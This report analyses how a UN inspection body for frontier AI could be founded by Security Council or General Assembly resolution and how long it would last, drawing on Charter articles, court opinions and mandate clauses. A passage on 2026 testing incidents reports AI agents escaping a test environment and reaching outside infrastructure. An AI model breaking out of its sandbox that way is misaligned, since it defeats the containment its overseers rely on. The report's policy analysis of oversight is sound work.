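# How long a UN inspection body for advanced AI would last without a treaty

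## What would a UN inspection body for advanced AI be, and who wants one?

A UN inspection body for advanced AI would check, on behalf of the UN's member states, what the developers of frontier AI are doing. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, build these models. No such body exists as of late November 2026. In September, 22 political leaders asked UN members to explore creating one, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres supports the idea.

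States could found the body by treaty, as they did the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), or a UN organ could create it by resolution. A resolution is much faster, but the organ that passes it can later change or abolish the body, and haste may leave the body's mandate (its tasks, powers and duration) unsettled. How long a body created by resolution would last depends a good deal on which organ created it.

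### The two organs and how they vote

Two UN bodies in which member states vote, the Security Council and the General Assembly, could create an inspectorate. The Council has 15 members. Five are permanent: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. A substantive resolution needs nine votes in favour, and any permanent member can veto it by voting against, even if the other 14 members support it. Abstaining does not count as a veto, so a resolution can pass with nine votes even if several permanent members abstain. The Council appeals to those who want inspections because, once it finds a threat to the peace, Chapter VII of the UN Charter lets it impose measures that bind every UN member, including those that object.

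On 23 September 2026, the Security Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), France, which chaired the meeting, argued that AI falls within the Council's remit because it makes cyber, biological and chemical expertise with both peaceful and harmful uses easier to obtain.

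Each of the 193 member states has one vote in the UN General Assembly, and none has a veto. An ordinary resolution passes if more states vote yes than no; abstentions are not counted. Budget decisions and recommendations on peace and security need a two-thirds majority. The Assembly can decide internal UN matters, including whether to create new UN bodies, but most of the resolutions it addresses to states are recommendations. It could therefore create an AI inspectorate, but it could not order a government to let the inspectors in.

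### Resolution or treaty

A subsidiary organ is a body that a political organ of the UN creates by resolution to carry out part of its work. A treaty body is based on an agreement that states have ratified, and UN political organs cannot vote to dissolve it.

A UN resolution can create a body much faster than a treaty can. When the permanent members agree, the Council can draft and adopt a resolution within days. The Assembly takes longer, but it adopted the resolution founding its scientific panel on AI on 26 August 2025, and the panel's 40 experts began their term less than six months later, on 12 February 2026 (Mills, 2026, *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*). The treaty that created the OPCW took years to negotiate, opened for signature in January 1993, and entered into force in April 1997.

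Consent is the harder matter. A treaty binds only the states that ratify it, and a state that dislikes inspections can stay outside. A body founded by the Assembly would need the host government's agreement for every visit. Only a Chapter VII resolution could oblige an unwilling state, and the United States and China can each veto one. So at the moment of founding, all the routes run into the same obstacle: inspectors reach an American or a Chinese data centre only if Washington or Beijing accepts it, or at least declines to stop it. (The United States opposes a global regulator; China has called for stronger international frameworks.)

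A subsidiary organ also acts on behalf of the whole UN from its first day, while a treaty body starts with only the countries that have joined. The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July 2026, had 29 signatories by Mills's count.

Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the Assembly on 26 September that states should consider a UN framework convention on AI safeguards. The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* describes a framework convention as a broad treaty that sets out principles and creates institutions for cooperation; the UN's climate convention is the model. Balakrishnan also said that countries may need an AI institution with some of the functions of the International Telecommunication Union, which sets technical standards, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which carries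 out verification. CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards* reports his view that the difficulty is that states do not trust one another while they compete strategically over advanced technology.

Parliamentarians for Global Action, a network of legislators, has endorsed Singapore's proposal. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* reports that by 23 November, 58 legislators from 36 countries had signed the network's declaration, which urges the Assembly to pass a resolution that starts negotiations. Such a resolution would open talks on a convention but would not create an inspectorate in the meantime.

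### What inspectors might check

Computing chips are the closest thing in AI to the material that nuclear inspectors count. Training a frontier model takes very large numbers of specialised processors, housed in data centres whose heavy electricity use is easy to notice. Inspectors could count the chips, record where they are and compare a site's power use with what its operator has declared. They could also examine training runs, the long computations in which a model acquires its abilities, to check whether developers have declared every run and its true size. They could test finished models before release for dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological weapons, and they could collect incident reports from developers and check them against the developers' records.

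At the Council's September meeting, most of the requests from industry leaders and scientists concerned tests and incidents. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, wanted common standards for testing models, better verification systems and international reporting of serious incidents, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, asked for standards for measuring capabilities and a rapid way to report and classify incidents. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, asked for a common definition of an AI incident. These measures are less intrusive than counting chips or auditing a training run, which would take inspectors into facilities that governments treat as strategic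 assets. Developers already rate their own models before release, and an outside body could begin by checking those ratings.

The incidents of 2026 are a reason to inspect AI systems during testing as well as at release. In July, OpenAI's software agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped a test environment and reached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic reported that its systems had reached third parties' systems after a configuration error gave them internet access. As Biometric Update points out, these incidents happened during testing, before the systems reached customers. Inspections only at release would have come too late for all of them.

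### The Call of September 2026

The most prominent request for a new institution came on 21 September 2026, when Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a one-page statement during the Assembly's annual gathering of leaders. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) contains the full text and the names of the first 22 signatories. The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks, and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN member states to build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

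A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a model requires extra precautions. OpenAI, for example, rates its models against "High" and "Critical" thresholds for cyber capabilities. The Call names no threshold and does not say who would decide that a model had crossed one.

The rest of the wording is just as loose, presumably because that made the statement easier to sign. "Enable verification" could describe an inspectorate with its own staff and a right of entry, or an office that publishes test methods for national agencies to use. "Explore creating" commits nobody to create anything. The Hindustan Times (2026) notes that the statement is not binding and creates neither an agency nor compulsory global testing. The signatories also did not choose between a treaty and a resolution, or specify how long the institution's mandate should run. If diplomats turned this language into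 a founding resolution without settling those points, they would create a body with an undetermined mandate.

The Call's 22 signatories represent 20 states and the European Commission. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the Commission. The states include Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya, Türkiye, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates, but no permanent member of the Security Council. Bahrain, Denmark and Latvia hold elected Council seats in 2026, which leaves the group six votes short of the nine it needs, even without a veto. States that haven't signed are not necessarily opposed. The British and French foreign ministers both spoke for public control of the technology at the Council's meeting two days later, and the Call remains open for signature.

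### Guterres and the call from Bridgetown

Guterres welcomed the September statement and endorsed its idea of an institution in nearly the same words. On 23 November 2026, at the close of a Special Summit on AI Safety that the UN and Barbados held in Bridgetown, he asked member states to develop, "within the next year", a multilateral framework for AI risk management "backed by independent and credible oversight", according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. The next day he told the Security Council that states should agree on common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to evaluate and verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

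A framework for risk management is a set of shared principles and procedures, and "oversight" need not mean inspectors. The summit did not aim at a treaty or binding rules. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, said the framework should help each country develop its own ways of evaluating and managing risk, according to Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*. An international body that carried out its own inspections would go well beyond that. Guterres also leaves office at the end of December, so most of the one-year period he set will fall under his successor. He has said he will recommend the subject to that person.

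### What the UN has created so far

That Assembly resolution of August 2025 created the UN's existing AI bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, led by two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. It writes a yearly report on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting where states, companies and civil society discuss topics such as transparency and the gap in AI capacity between countries. Chatham House's *Can the UN’s new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) calls the two bodies "mostly powerless". Neither can enforce anything, and neither covers military AI.

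Neither the Panel nor the Dialogue can carry out inspections. The Panel assesses research and evidence that others produce. It has described the Hugging Face break-in in a thematic brief, but it has no right to demand a developer's records or enter a data centre. The Dialogue is a conference and has no investigators.

The newest draft resolution would not change this. In late November the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and development questions, approved the draft, a Russian text supporting the Panel and the Dialogue, by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), citing the UN's press release, gives 47 abstentions, while the Russian outlet 72news.ru gives 42 in *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026). The text concerns non-military AI and affirms the UN's role in bringing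 countries together to discuss it. The full Assembly is due to vote on the draft in December.

The 2025 resolution passed by consensus, but fifteen months later the Assembly split over the Russian draft. China voted for it, the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union objected to it, and Norway, which had helped launch the Call, voted against. Canada described its objections as mainly procedural, so the vote is poor evidence of what states think about inspection. It does suggest that founding an inspectorate through the Assembly could be difficult. The 79 votes in favour were 58 per cent of the votes cast for or against, enough for a simple majority. If the Assembly treated an inspection body as a question of peace and security, the proposal would need two thirds, or 91 votes on the same turnout.

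The Assembly will hold an informal plenary on responsible AI on 15 December 2026, and the next Global Dialogue follows in May 2027. Advocates of an inspection body could use both meetings to build support, but creating the body would require a further text that nobody has yet put to a vote.

### Four tests of whether such a body lasts

A UN body can exist legally for years after it has stopped doing its job, so this report counts a body as durable only if it passes four tests.

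1. **It exists in law.** The organ that created it has not abolished it, and its mandate has not expired.
2. **It has access.** Its inspectors can get to the places, records, people and models that their task requires. For AI this includes remote access to a model, since a good part of the testing needs no visit.
3. **It has money and staff.** Someone pays for it reliably, and it can hire and keep people who understand frontier systems.
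4. **States rely on its findings.** Governments use its reports when they decide something, including reports they would rather not have received.

A body that passes the first test but cannot carry out its main task is dormant. A body can pass the other three tests to varying degrees, and failing one tends to lead to failing others. Inspectors without access have little to report, and governments have little reason to pay for reports that contain nothing new.

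The Scientific Panel illustrates how the tests apply to a real institution. It exists in law, with three-year terms for its members and an assessment of both mechanisms due in 2028. It has no right of access, but it does not need one to write an annual report. Its funding is less secure, because the secretariat that serves it apparently depends on voluntary contributions, including from technology firms, and Chatham House reports worries about both its sustainability and its independence. The problem would be worse for an inspectorate, since the firms that might pay for it are the ones it would inspect. As for reliance, Bengio's briefing to the Security Council in September shows that governments listen to the Panel. But no government has yet had to act on a UN body's finding that a particular company in a particular country has built something it should not have.

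## What legal authority would the body rest on?

A government's duty to act on the body's findings would depend on which articles of the UN Charter the founders used. The Charter is itself a treaty that every member state has accepted, so a body created by resolution would draw on promises states made when they joined the UN. They promised to carry out the Security Council's decisions, but made no such promise about the General Assembly's, except to pay their share of the budget it approves.

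### The Security Council route

To give inspectors a right of entry, the Council would combine four articles of the United Nations Charter.

The body's legal authority would start with Article 39 of the UN Charter, under which the Security Council determines that there is a "threat to the peace, breach of the peace, or act of aggression". AI could realistically qualify only as a threat. Without that finding, the Council can still investigate a situation that might lead to friction between states (Article 34) and recommend ways to settle it, but it cannot use the coercive powers of Chapter VII.

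The Council would then choose a measure under Article 41, which covers everything short of armed force. The article's examples are trade embargoes, cuts in transport and communications, and the breaking of diplomatic relations. It mentions neither inspections nor criminal courts, but the Council created the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) in 1993. Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb charged by the tribunal, argued that the Council had no power to set it up. The appeals judges rejected his argument in the ICTY's *Decision on the Defence Motion for Interlocutory Appeal on Jurisdiction* (1995). They read the list in Article 41 as a set of examples and held that the only condition is that a measure not involve armed force. They added that the UN can itself do anything under the article that it can have its members do, provided it has the resources. On that reasoning,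 an inspectorate is at least as easy to justify as a criminal court.

Article 29 of the UN Charter lets the Security Council establish whatever subsidiary organs it thinks it needs, and the ICTY judges described this as the Council's only legal means of setting up such a body. An inspectorate created by the Council would therefore be a subsidiary organ, however much independence its founders wanted for it.

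Under Article 25 of the UN Charter, members "agree to accept and carry out the decisions of the Security Council", so even states without a seat on the Council must comply. A government could not object that its data centres are a domestic matter, because Article 2(7), which keeps the UN out of essentially domestic matters, makes an exception for enforcement measures under Chapter VII.

The wording of the resolution matters a great deal. In 1970 the Council declared South Africa's continued presence in Namibia illegal, without invoking Chapter VII. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, advised in its *Namibia* opinion of 1971 that the declaration was still binding. The judges said that whether a resolution binds depends on its language, the debates that led to it and the Charter provisions that the Council invoked. States must admit inspectors if the Council "decides"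 that they shall, but if it only "encourages" them to "enable verification", the September Call's phrase, governments could argue for years about whether they had to do anything. Even a binding duty does not guarantee access. South Africa ignored the opinion and stayed in Namibia until 1990.

### The General Assembly route

Article 22 of the UN Charter lets the General Assembly establish subsidiary organs, just as Article 29 lets the Security Council. Under Articles 10 and 11, the Assembly may discuss nearly anything, but unlike the Council, it can only recommend what states should do. It must refer any question of peace and security that requires "action" to the Council. Under Article 12, it may not make recommendations on a dispute or situation that the Council is dealing with, unless the Council asks.

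The ICJ considered those limits in *Certain Expenses of the United Nations* (1962). After the Suez crisis of 1956, the Assembly had sent a peacekeeping force to Egypt with Egypt's agreement. Several governments, including the Soviet Union's, refused to pay for it, arguing that only the Council could take such action. The judges disagreed, reasoning that the Council's responsibility for peace is "primary", which leaves some for the Assembly. The Assembly can therefore organise an operation that the host state accepts, although only the Council can order enforcement against a state.

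An AI inspectorate founded by the General Assembly would depend on governments' consent, as the UN peacekeeping force in Egypt did. It could hire staff, publish methods and visit any laboratory whose government agreed. It could also test models remotely under agreements with their developers, as long as no government blocked it. But a government could withdraw its consent, as Egypt did in 1967 when it asked the peacekeepers to leave and the Secretary-General withdrew them.

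### What the creator can hand over and take back

A political organ can give a subsidiary organ work that the political organ could not do itself. The leading case began in 1953, when the Secretary-General asked the General Assembly for $179,420 to pay compensation in eleven cases that UN staff had won before the Administrative Tribunal, an employment court the Assembly had founded in 1949. Some governments thought the Assembly could refuse because it had created the tribunal, and a subordinate body could not give it orders.

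The International Court of Justice held in *Effect of Awards of Compensation Made by the United Nations Administrative Tribunal* (1954) that the General Assembly had to pay the compensation the tribunal awarded. The judges relied on the tribunal's statute, which the Assembly had written. Under the statute, the tribunal's judgments were "final and without appeal", the tribunal settled disputes about its own competence, and the Assembly could not dismiss a member unless all the other members found him unsuited. The judges concluded that the tribunal was a real court whose judgments bound the UN, including the Assembly as one of its organs. The Assembly could have provided for a right of appeal when it adopted the statute, but it had not.

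The judges also answered the objection that the Assembly had no judicial powers to delegate. They said it had founded the tribunal under its power to regulate relations with UN staff, not by delegating its own functions, and that a court was a suitable means of regulating those relations. The ICTY judges relied on this answer in the Tadić case. They reasoned that the Council may create a court as an instrument for restoring peace even though it is not a court itself, just as the Assembly could send a peacekeeping force even though it has no army.

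The Assembly could not rely on the staff tribunal precedent to give inspectors a right of entry that it lacks itself. The tribunal's judgments bound only the UN, and the Assembly has authority over the UN's internal affairs. Inspectors with a right of entry would need authority over states, but the Assembly can only make recommendations to them. The Council does have that authority, but it probably could not delegate all of it, because Article 39 names the Council as the body that determines whether a threat exists. Inspectors could report that a model had crossed a capability threshold, but the Council would still have to decide whether this threatened the peace and what to do about it.

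The *Effect of Awards* opinion states that the Assembly could abolish the tribunal by repealing its statute, or amend the statute to allow review of future judgments. But the Assembly could not keep the tribunal and ignore judgments the tribunal had already passed. The Assembly later added a review procedure in 1955 and replaced the tribunal with a new system at the end of 2009.

The ICTY judges resisted the idea that the Security Council had complete control over their tribunal. But their argument depended on the tribunal being a court, because every court has the power to rule on its own jurisdiction. Inspectors find facts and report them, so they could not make the same argument. Nothing in these cases would oblige the Council to accept their reports or prevent it from ending their work halfway through an inspection. Even judicial status protects a tribunal's judgments rather than its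 existence, and the ICTY closed at the end of 2017 on terms the Council had set.

### Could advanced AI count as a threat to the peace?

Nothing in the UN Charter prevents the Security Council from treating advanced AI as a threat to peace. Security Council Report's *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026) points out that the Charter's provisions on peace and security are about effects and do not depend on any particular technology. The Council has also applied the idea of a threat well beyond armed conflict. In 2014 it found that the extent of the Ebola outbreak in Africa was a threat to international peace and security. In 2020 it described the COVID-19 pandemic, which killed far more people, only as "likely to endanger" peace, a weaker phrase that does not open the way to Chapter VII. The scale of the harm evidently did not determine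 the finding. These findings are political and depend on whether enough Council members want to make them.

The Security Council's powers have legal limits, but no court routinely enforces them. The ICTY judges called a threat to the peace "more of a political concept" than a legal one, but they insisted that the Council must stay within the purposes and principles of the Charter. In a passage the ICTY judges quote from the *Namibia* opinion, the ICJ disclaimed any power of judicial review over the decisions of UN organs. It examined objections to the resolutions before it only because its own answer depended on them, and the ICTY examined the legality of its own founding for the same reason. A state that thought the Council had misused Article 39 against AI developers would have to wait for the question to arise in some other case.

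How AI would fit under Article 39 is largely unexplored. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict* lists this among five gaps in the Council's practice and calls the implications of AI for findings under that article "underdeveloped". This is partly because the Council's founders designed it to deal with identifiable actors and conduct attributable to them. With AI, the actor may be a private company or a system whose workings are hard to observe, and the infrastructure may be spread over several countries.

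An actual attack would be the easiest case. Suppose agents like those that reached Hugging Face's infrastructure in July had shut down another country's power grid. The Council could treat this like any other cross-border attack, once its members agreed on who was responsible. But a finding about one incident would most naturally support measures against those responsible, and would be a weak basis for a permanent inspectorate covering the whole industry.

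Misuse by terrorists would give a broader basis. In September 2025 Morocco suggested that the Council could consider something like resolution 1540, which deals with non-state actors' access to weapons of mass destruction, for AI in the hands of terrorists and other such groups. Permanent members might accept this fairly easily, since it is aimed at none of them. It would justify rules about who can obtain a dangerous model, but would do much less to justify auditing the training runs of a company that guards its models well.

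For inspectors to examine developers simply because they build frontier AI, the Council would have to find that building it is itself a threat, for example because people might lose control of it. That would mean acting before the harm occurred, which Council members have been reluctant to commit to. In October 2024 they agreed on a statement about scientific developments, the Council's first text devoted to technology and peace. Early drafts mentioned the need to "anticipate" the effects of new technology, but according to Security Council Report, the negotiators dropped that word, along with references to expert advice and a request that the Secretary-General cover scientific advances in his reports.

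Russia has since questioned how AI, as a general theme, relates to the Council's mandate. France, Denmark, Greece and Slovenia took the opposite view in a joint statement on 31 December 2025, which linked AI to the Council's responsibility for peace. The Stimson Center, an American think tank, notes that even they avoided taking a position on how to govern AI.

The Security Council could lawfully find that frontier AI threatens the peace, and it is hard to see which court would overturn the finding. The difficulty is political, because even a new subsidiary body would require consensus among the permanent members, and the NYU Center sees no sign of it.

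### How a resolution would reach a company

A binding resolution would still not bind OpenAI or Anthropic, because Article 25 applies to UN members, which are states. The UN has no legislature, as the ICTY judges noted in the Tadić case. Each government would have to pass a law or issue an order requiring firms on its territory to open their data centres, hand over their training records and give inspectors access to their models, with penalties for refusal.

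Getting inspectors legal access to sites in the United States could take a while. The United Nations Participation Act of 1945 lets the president carry out Article 41 measures by restricting economic relations and communications with foreign countries. That power covers embargoes but is unlikely to extend to UN inspections of American data centres. Congress would probably have to pass a new law, as it did in 1998 for the OPCW's inspections of American chemical plants. Under the 1998 law, the government needs a warrant if the owner refuses entry. If Congress did nothing, the United States would be in breach of the Charter and the inspectors would still lack access.

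One practical advantage of a Chapter VII resolution over a treaty is that every UN member would have to pass a law requiring inspection, so a developer could not lawfully avoid it by moving its servers to a member state that had never joined the treaty.

### May the Council make rules for every state?

If the Security Council required all governments to regulate AI developers, it would revive a 25-year-old dispute over its imposing general duties on every state. Before 2001, its binding measures had mostly addressed a particular country or conflict. On 28 September 2001, after the 11 September attacks, it adopted resolution 1373, which required every state to criminalise the financing of terrorism and freeze terrorists' assets, with no end date. In April 2004 it adopted resolution 1540, which required every state to pass laws keeping nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from non-state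 actors.

Each resolution created a committee to track what states did. The Counter-Terrorism Committee assesses how each country has implemented resolution 1373 and began on-site visits in 2005, according to *United Nations Security Council (UNSC)*, a reference page from NTI, an American non-profit that works on weapons of mass destruction.

Critics regard both resolutions as legislation, and they argue that the Charter gives the Council no power to legislate. They read Chapter VII as letting the Council respond to a particular crisis, with powers that end when the crisis does. They think general rules for an indefinite future belong in treaties, which each state can accept or refuse. They also consider it unfair for 15 states to write rules for 193 when five of the 15 can veto any rule that would hurt them.

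The Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, has acted on this objection. It thought that resolution 1887, a later Council text on nuclear weapons, did not adequately reflect its positions. According to NTI, its representatives insisted on keeping references to the resolution out of Assembly drafts and the final document of the 2010 Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference. Egypt made the same argument about cyber threats in June 2024, telling the Council that it "should not be utilized as a legislative body". Switzerland said at the same meeting that developing rules of behaviour was the Assembly's prerogative.

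Defenders of the Council argue that Article 39 covers "any threat to the peace" and does not require the threat to come from a named country or to end by a certain date. They add that measures against a worldwide danger have to apply everywhere. The ICTY judges accepted that the UN has no parliament, but they considered the Council's limited power to make binding decisions enough to create a court. Defenders can also cite *Certain Expenses*, in which the ICJ presumed that an action suited to one of the UN's purposes lies within the UN's powers. In addition, the Council adopted both resolutions unanimously, most governments have reported to the committees, many have changed their laws, and the 1540 Committee still exists.

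That defence is strong enough for a resolution requiring states to regulate their AI developers, but it is weaker for inspectors. Neither resolution gives anyone the right to enter a state's facilities without its agreement, and the Counter-Terrorism Committee visits only countries that consent. The Council has imposed compulsory inspections on a single country, Iraq, after a war, and has imposed general duties on all countries without them. A Chapter VII inspectorate for AI would combine general duties with compulsory inspections, which has no precedent.

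### What this means for how long the body lasts

No state could withdraw from a body the Security Council created under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, because no state would have joined it. Treaties often let their parties leave, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. To escape a Council decision, a government would have to try to leave the UN, and the Charter has no withdrawal clause. A government could still lock the inspectors out, but that would break international law, and the Council could respond with sanctions unless that government had a veto.

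The body itself would have no comparable protection. Its creator could end it without giving a reason, and the inspectors could not appeal to a court. A Council inspectorate paid for from the UN budget would also depend on the Assembly, which approves that budget under Article 17. *Certain Expenses* confirmed that members must pay their share of what the Assembly apportions, yet the Soviet Union and France kept refusing to pay after the opinion. The Council's voting rules may protect the body better than the law does, since any permanent member could veto a resolution to abolish it.

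## What does it mean to leave a mandate undetermined, and who can then end it?

A permanent member's veto protects an inspection body from abolition only if the body's mandate continues by default. If the mandate expires on a set date, the body needs a new resolution to survive, and a permanent member can veto that too. Who can end an "undetermined" mandate therefore depends on exactly what diplomats left unspecified.

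### Four things the founders can leave open

A UN mandate may have no expiry date. The UN military observers who have watched the ceasefire line in Kashmir since 1949 work under one. India has argued since 1972 that the mandate lapsed when it signed the Simla Agreement with Pakistan. The Secretary-General's position is that only the Security Council can end the mandate, and the observers have stayed.

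A mandate can have an end date and still lack a completion criterion, meaning the condition under which the work counts as finished. The Counter-Terrorism Committee Executive Directorate is the expert staff who help check how states carry out resolution 1373. In December 2010 the UN Security Council extended its mandate to 31 December 2013, according to UN Press' *Counter-Terrorism Committee Executive Directorate to Continue as Special Political Mission* (2010). The Council's *Resolution 1963* (2010) also scheduled an interim review by the middle of 2012. But the Council never set a level of compliance at which the directorate could close, and it kept extending the mandate after 2013.

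The organ that creates an inspection body may promise to review the body's future and then put off the decision, as the Security Council did for four years with its weapons inspectors for Iraq after the 2003 invasion.

Or the founders may not define what the body should examine. Resolution 1373, for example, never defined terrorism. Governments applied their own definitions, and the Counter-Terrorism Committee had to assess their laws without an agreed one. The equivalent for AI would be a resolution that sends inspectors to verify "frontier models" but gives no test for which models qualify.

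Of these omissions, only a missing expiry date makes a body harder to end. The others mostly give governments something to argue about while the body exists, which affects whether it gets access and whether anyone relies on its reports.

### Nine votes and no veto

A renewable mandate expires on a set date unless the Council votes to extend it, while an open-ended mandate continues until the Council votes to end it. Either decision takes nine votes and no veto. One permanent member can therefore end a body with a renewable mandate by vetoing its extension, or keep a body with an open-ended mandate by vetoing its abolition, even if the other 14 members disagree.

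Seven elected members can also block a resolution by abstaining or voting no, because that leaves it with at most eight of the nine votes it needs.

A Security Council vote on 17 September 2026 showed the difference between the two kinds of measure. Russia and China vetoed a one-year extension for the experts monitoring UN sanctions on Iran, although eleven members voted for it. Britain's ambassador said the sanctions remained binding on every state, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026). Russia and China deny that those sanctions exist, but Britain, France or the United States could veto any resolution declaring them over.

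A permanent member can keep an open-ended measure in force by vetoing the resolution that would end it. David Caron, an American international lawyer, called this the reverse veto in "The Legitimacy of the Collective Authority of the Security Council" (*American Journal of International Law*, 1993). An ordinary veto stops the Council from acting, but once the Council has adopted a measure, that measure becomes the status quo and a veto preserves it.

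Caron was concerned about legitimacy, and Iraq was the pressing case when he wrote. The Council had imposed sanctions in 1990 with no end date, and in 1991 it tied their removal largely to disarmament. That same year, American officials said the sanctions should stay for as long as Saddam Hussein held power. The Council had never adopted that condition, but the United States could enforce it by refusing to let the sanctions end. States that vote for an open-ended measure therefore give each permanent member control over when it ends, and possibly over its purpose. Caron thought the Council could reduce this problem by setting the terms for ending a measure in the original resolution, including an easier voting rule for ending it.

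Under an open-ended mandate, the reverse veto means that inspectors need only one of the five permanent members to want them to continue, an advantage Caron was not looking for. Inspectors who depend on the continued goodwill of all five are in a weak position the first time they report something unwelcome.

The Council might avoid the veto by treating a decision on the body's future as procedural, though probably not for a body of this kind. Article 27 of the Charter lets any nine members decide procedural matters, and in 1945 the four governments that sponsored the San Francisco conference listed the creation of subsidiary bodies among such matters. The Council relied on that reading in 1959 to set up a fact-finding subcommittee on Laos despite a Soviet vote against. But the sponsors also said that a permanent member could veto the preliminary decision on whether a matter is procedural.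 Neither the United States nor China seems likely to accept that the future of inspectors with a right to enter its data centres is a procedural matter.

### If one permanent member turns against the inspectors

Suppose the Council sets up an AI inspectorate in 2027. In 2029 the inspectors report that a developer left a large training run out of its declaration. The developer is based in one of the five permanent members, whose government denies the finding and wants the inspectors gone. The other 14 Council members still support them.

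| Term in the founding resolution | If the Council adopts nothing | What the hostile member can do alone | What the body's supporters need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed term of three years | The mandate expires in 2030 | End the body by vetoing an extension | Nine votes, and the hostile member must at least abstain |
| Open-ended mandate | The body continues | Veto changes to the mandate, but not end it | One permanent member willing to veto abolition, or seven members who withhold their votes |
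| Initial period of one year, after which the body continues unless the Council decides otherwise | The body continues after 2028 | Veto changes to the mandate, but not end it | The same as for an open-ended mandate |

If the mandate has a fixed term, one hostile permanent member of the Security Council can end the body by vetoing an extension, even if the other 14 members vote for it. That member might not have to cast the veto. As the expiry date approached, it could offer to abstain in return for a narrower mandate, perhaps one that covered only declared sites, and the body's supporters would have to accept weaker inspections or lose the inspectors altogether.

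Under the other two arrangements, the hostile government would need eight more votes to abolish the body. Years of lobbying might win over the elected members as their seats changed hands, but any of the other four permanent members could still veto abolition.

The hostile government could do a good deal of damage without abolishing the body, because it could veto any amendment to the mandate. If the 2027 resolution defined frontier models by the amount of computation used to train them, and developers then found ways to reach the same abilities with much less, inspectors would need a new definition, which one permanent member could block. The body would then be dormant in the terms used here, since inspectors would keep their offices and legal authority while the most capable models fell outside their remit.

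Appointments are another weak point, and an open-ended mandate would not have filled the empty seats on the expert panel on Iran. The Council has to agree on the panel's experts by consensus, so the panel had no members for a year before Russia and China vetoed its extension, according to UNN's *Russia and China ended the UN mandate for independent monitoring of sanctions*. The National reports that the two countries had rejected eight candidates whom the UN Secretariat proposed in April.

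### Two clauses the Council has actually used

The Council has twice written into a founding resolution that a body continues unless the Council decides otherwise. The difference between the two versions later mattered.

In the older example, from Kosovo, the Council authorised a UN civil administration and an international military force for the territory on 10 June 1999, at the end of NATO's air war against Yugoslavia. Paragraph 19 of the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1244* (1999) establishes both for "an initial period of 12 months, to continue thereafter unless the Security Council decides ...". The vote was 14 to none, with China abstaining.

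That clause kept the arrangement going after several of its sponsors wanted to replace it. In July 2007 Western governments shelved a draft resolution that would have led to a different international presence, because they expected Russia to veto it. Kosovo declared independence in February 2008, and the United States, Britain and France recognised it. Russia did not, and it regards resolution 1244 as confirming that Kosovo is part of Serbia. The UN mission easily survived in law and was still in Kosovo in 2025, but it did much less well at governing Kosovo, the task the Council had given it. It gave up most of its governing functions, and an EU mission took on much of the work with police and courts.

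The Council used a different version in December 2010 for the International Residual Mechanism for Criminal Tribunals, which took over the remaining work of the tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda. The Mechanism supervises sentences, protects witnesses and keeps the archives. *Resolution 1966* gave it an initial period of four years. Under paragraph 17, it "shall continue to operate for subsequent periods of two years following each such review", again "unless the Security Council decides otherwise". The resolution passed with 14 votes in favour and Russia abstaining (UN Security Council, 2010).

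Russia has since found it difficult to get around the clause. During the 2024 review, it commented on almost every paragraph of the draft resolution and pushed for a deadline for the Mechanism to transfer its remaining functions, according to Security Council Report's *June 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). China supported some of Russia's suggestions, but most other members opposed them. The Council adopted the text without the deadline, and Russia abstained.

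The 2026 review ended without a resolution because Council members could not agree on a text. The Mechanism's president, Gatti Santana (2026), submitted her assessment on 18 May. On 12 June, the Council debated how to preserve the Mechanism's legacy while closing it in an orderly way (UN News, *Security Council weighs future of UN war crimes mechanism as closure nears*, 2026). In its *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026), Security Council Report had expected members to adopt a text that month, since the chief prosecutor's term was due to end on 30 June.

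Russia's foreign ministry then said that the Mechanism had ceased to exist on 1 July, when the two-year extension of 2024 ran out, according to RIA Novosti's *В МИД прокомментировали прекращение существования МОМУТ* (2026). The ministry called this a natural result of years of inefficiency and offered to help close the Mechanism.

Nine Council members, including the United States, Britain and France, rejected the claim in a joint letter of 28 July (Newsbeast, *Σύγκρουση στον ΟΗΕ*, 2026). They argued that paragraph 17 keeps the Mechanism running after each review, that the Council had carried out its review even though it could not agree on an outcome, and that it had not decided to close the Mechanism. The Secretary-General had taken the same view in a letter to the Council on 1 July, in which he also said he had reappointed the judges and Gatti Santana as president.

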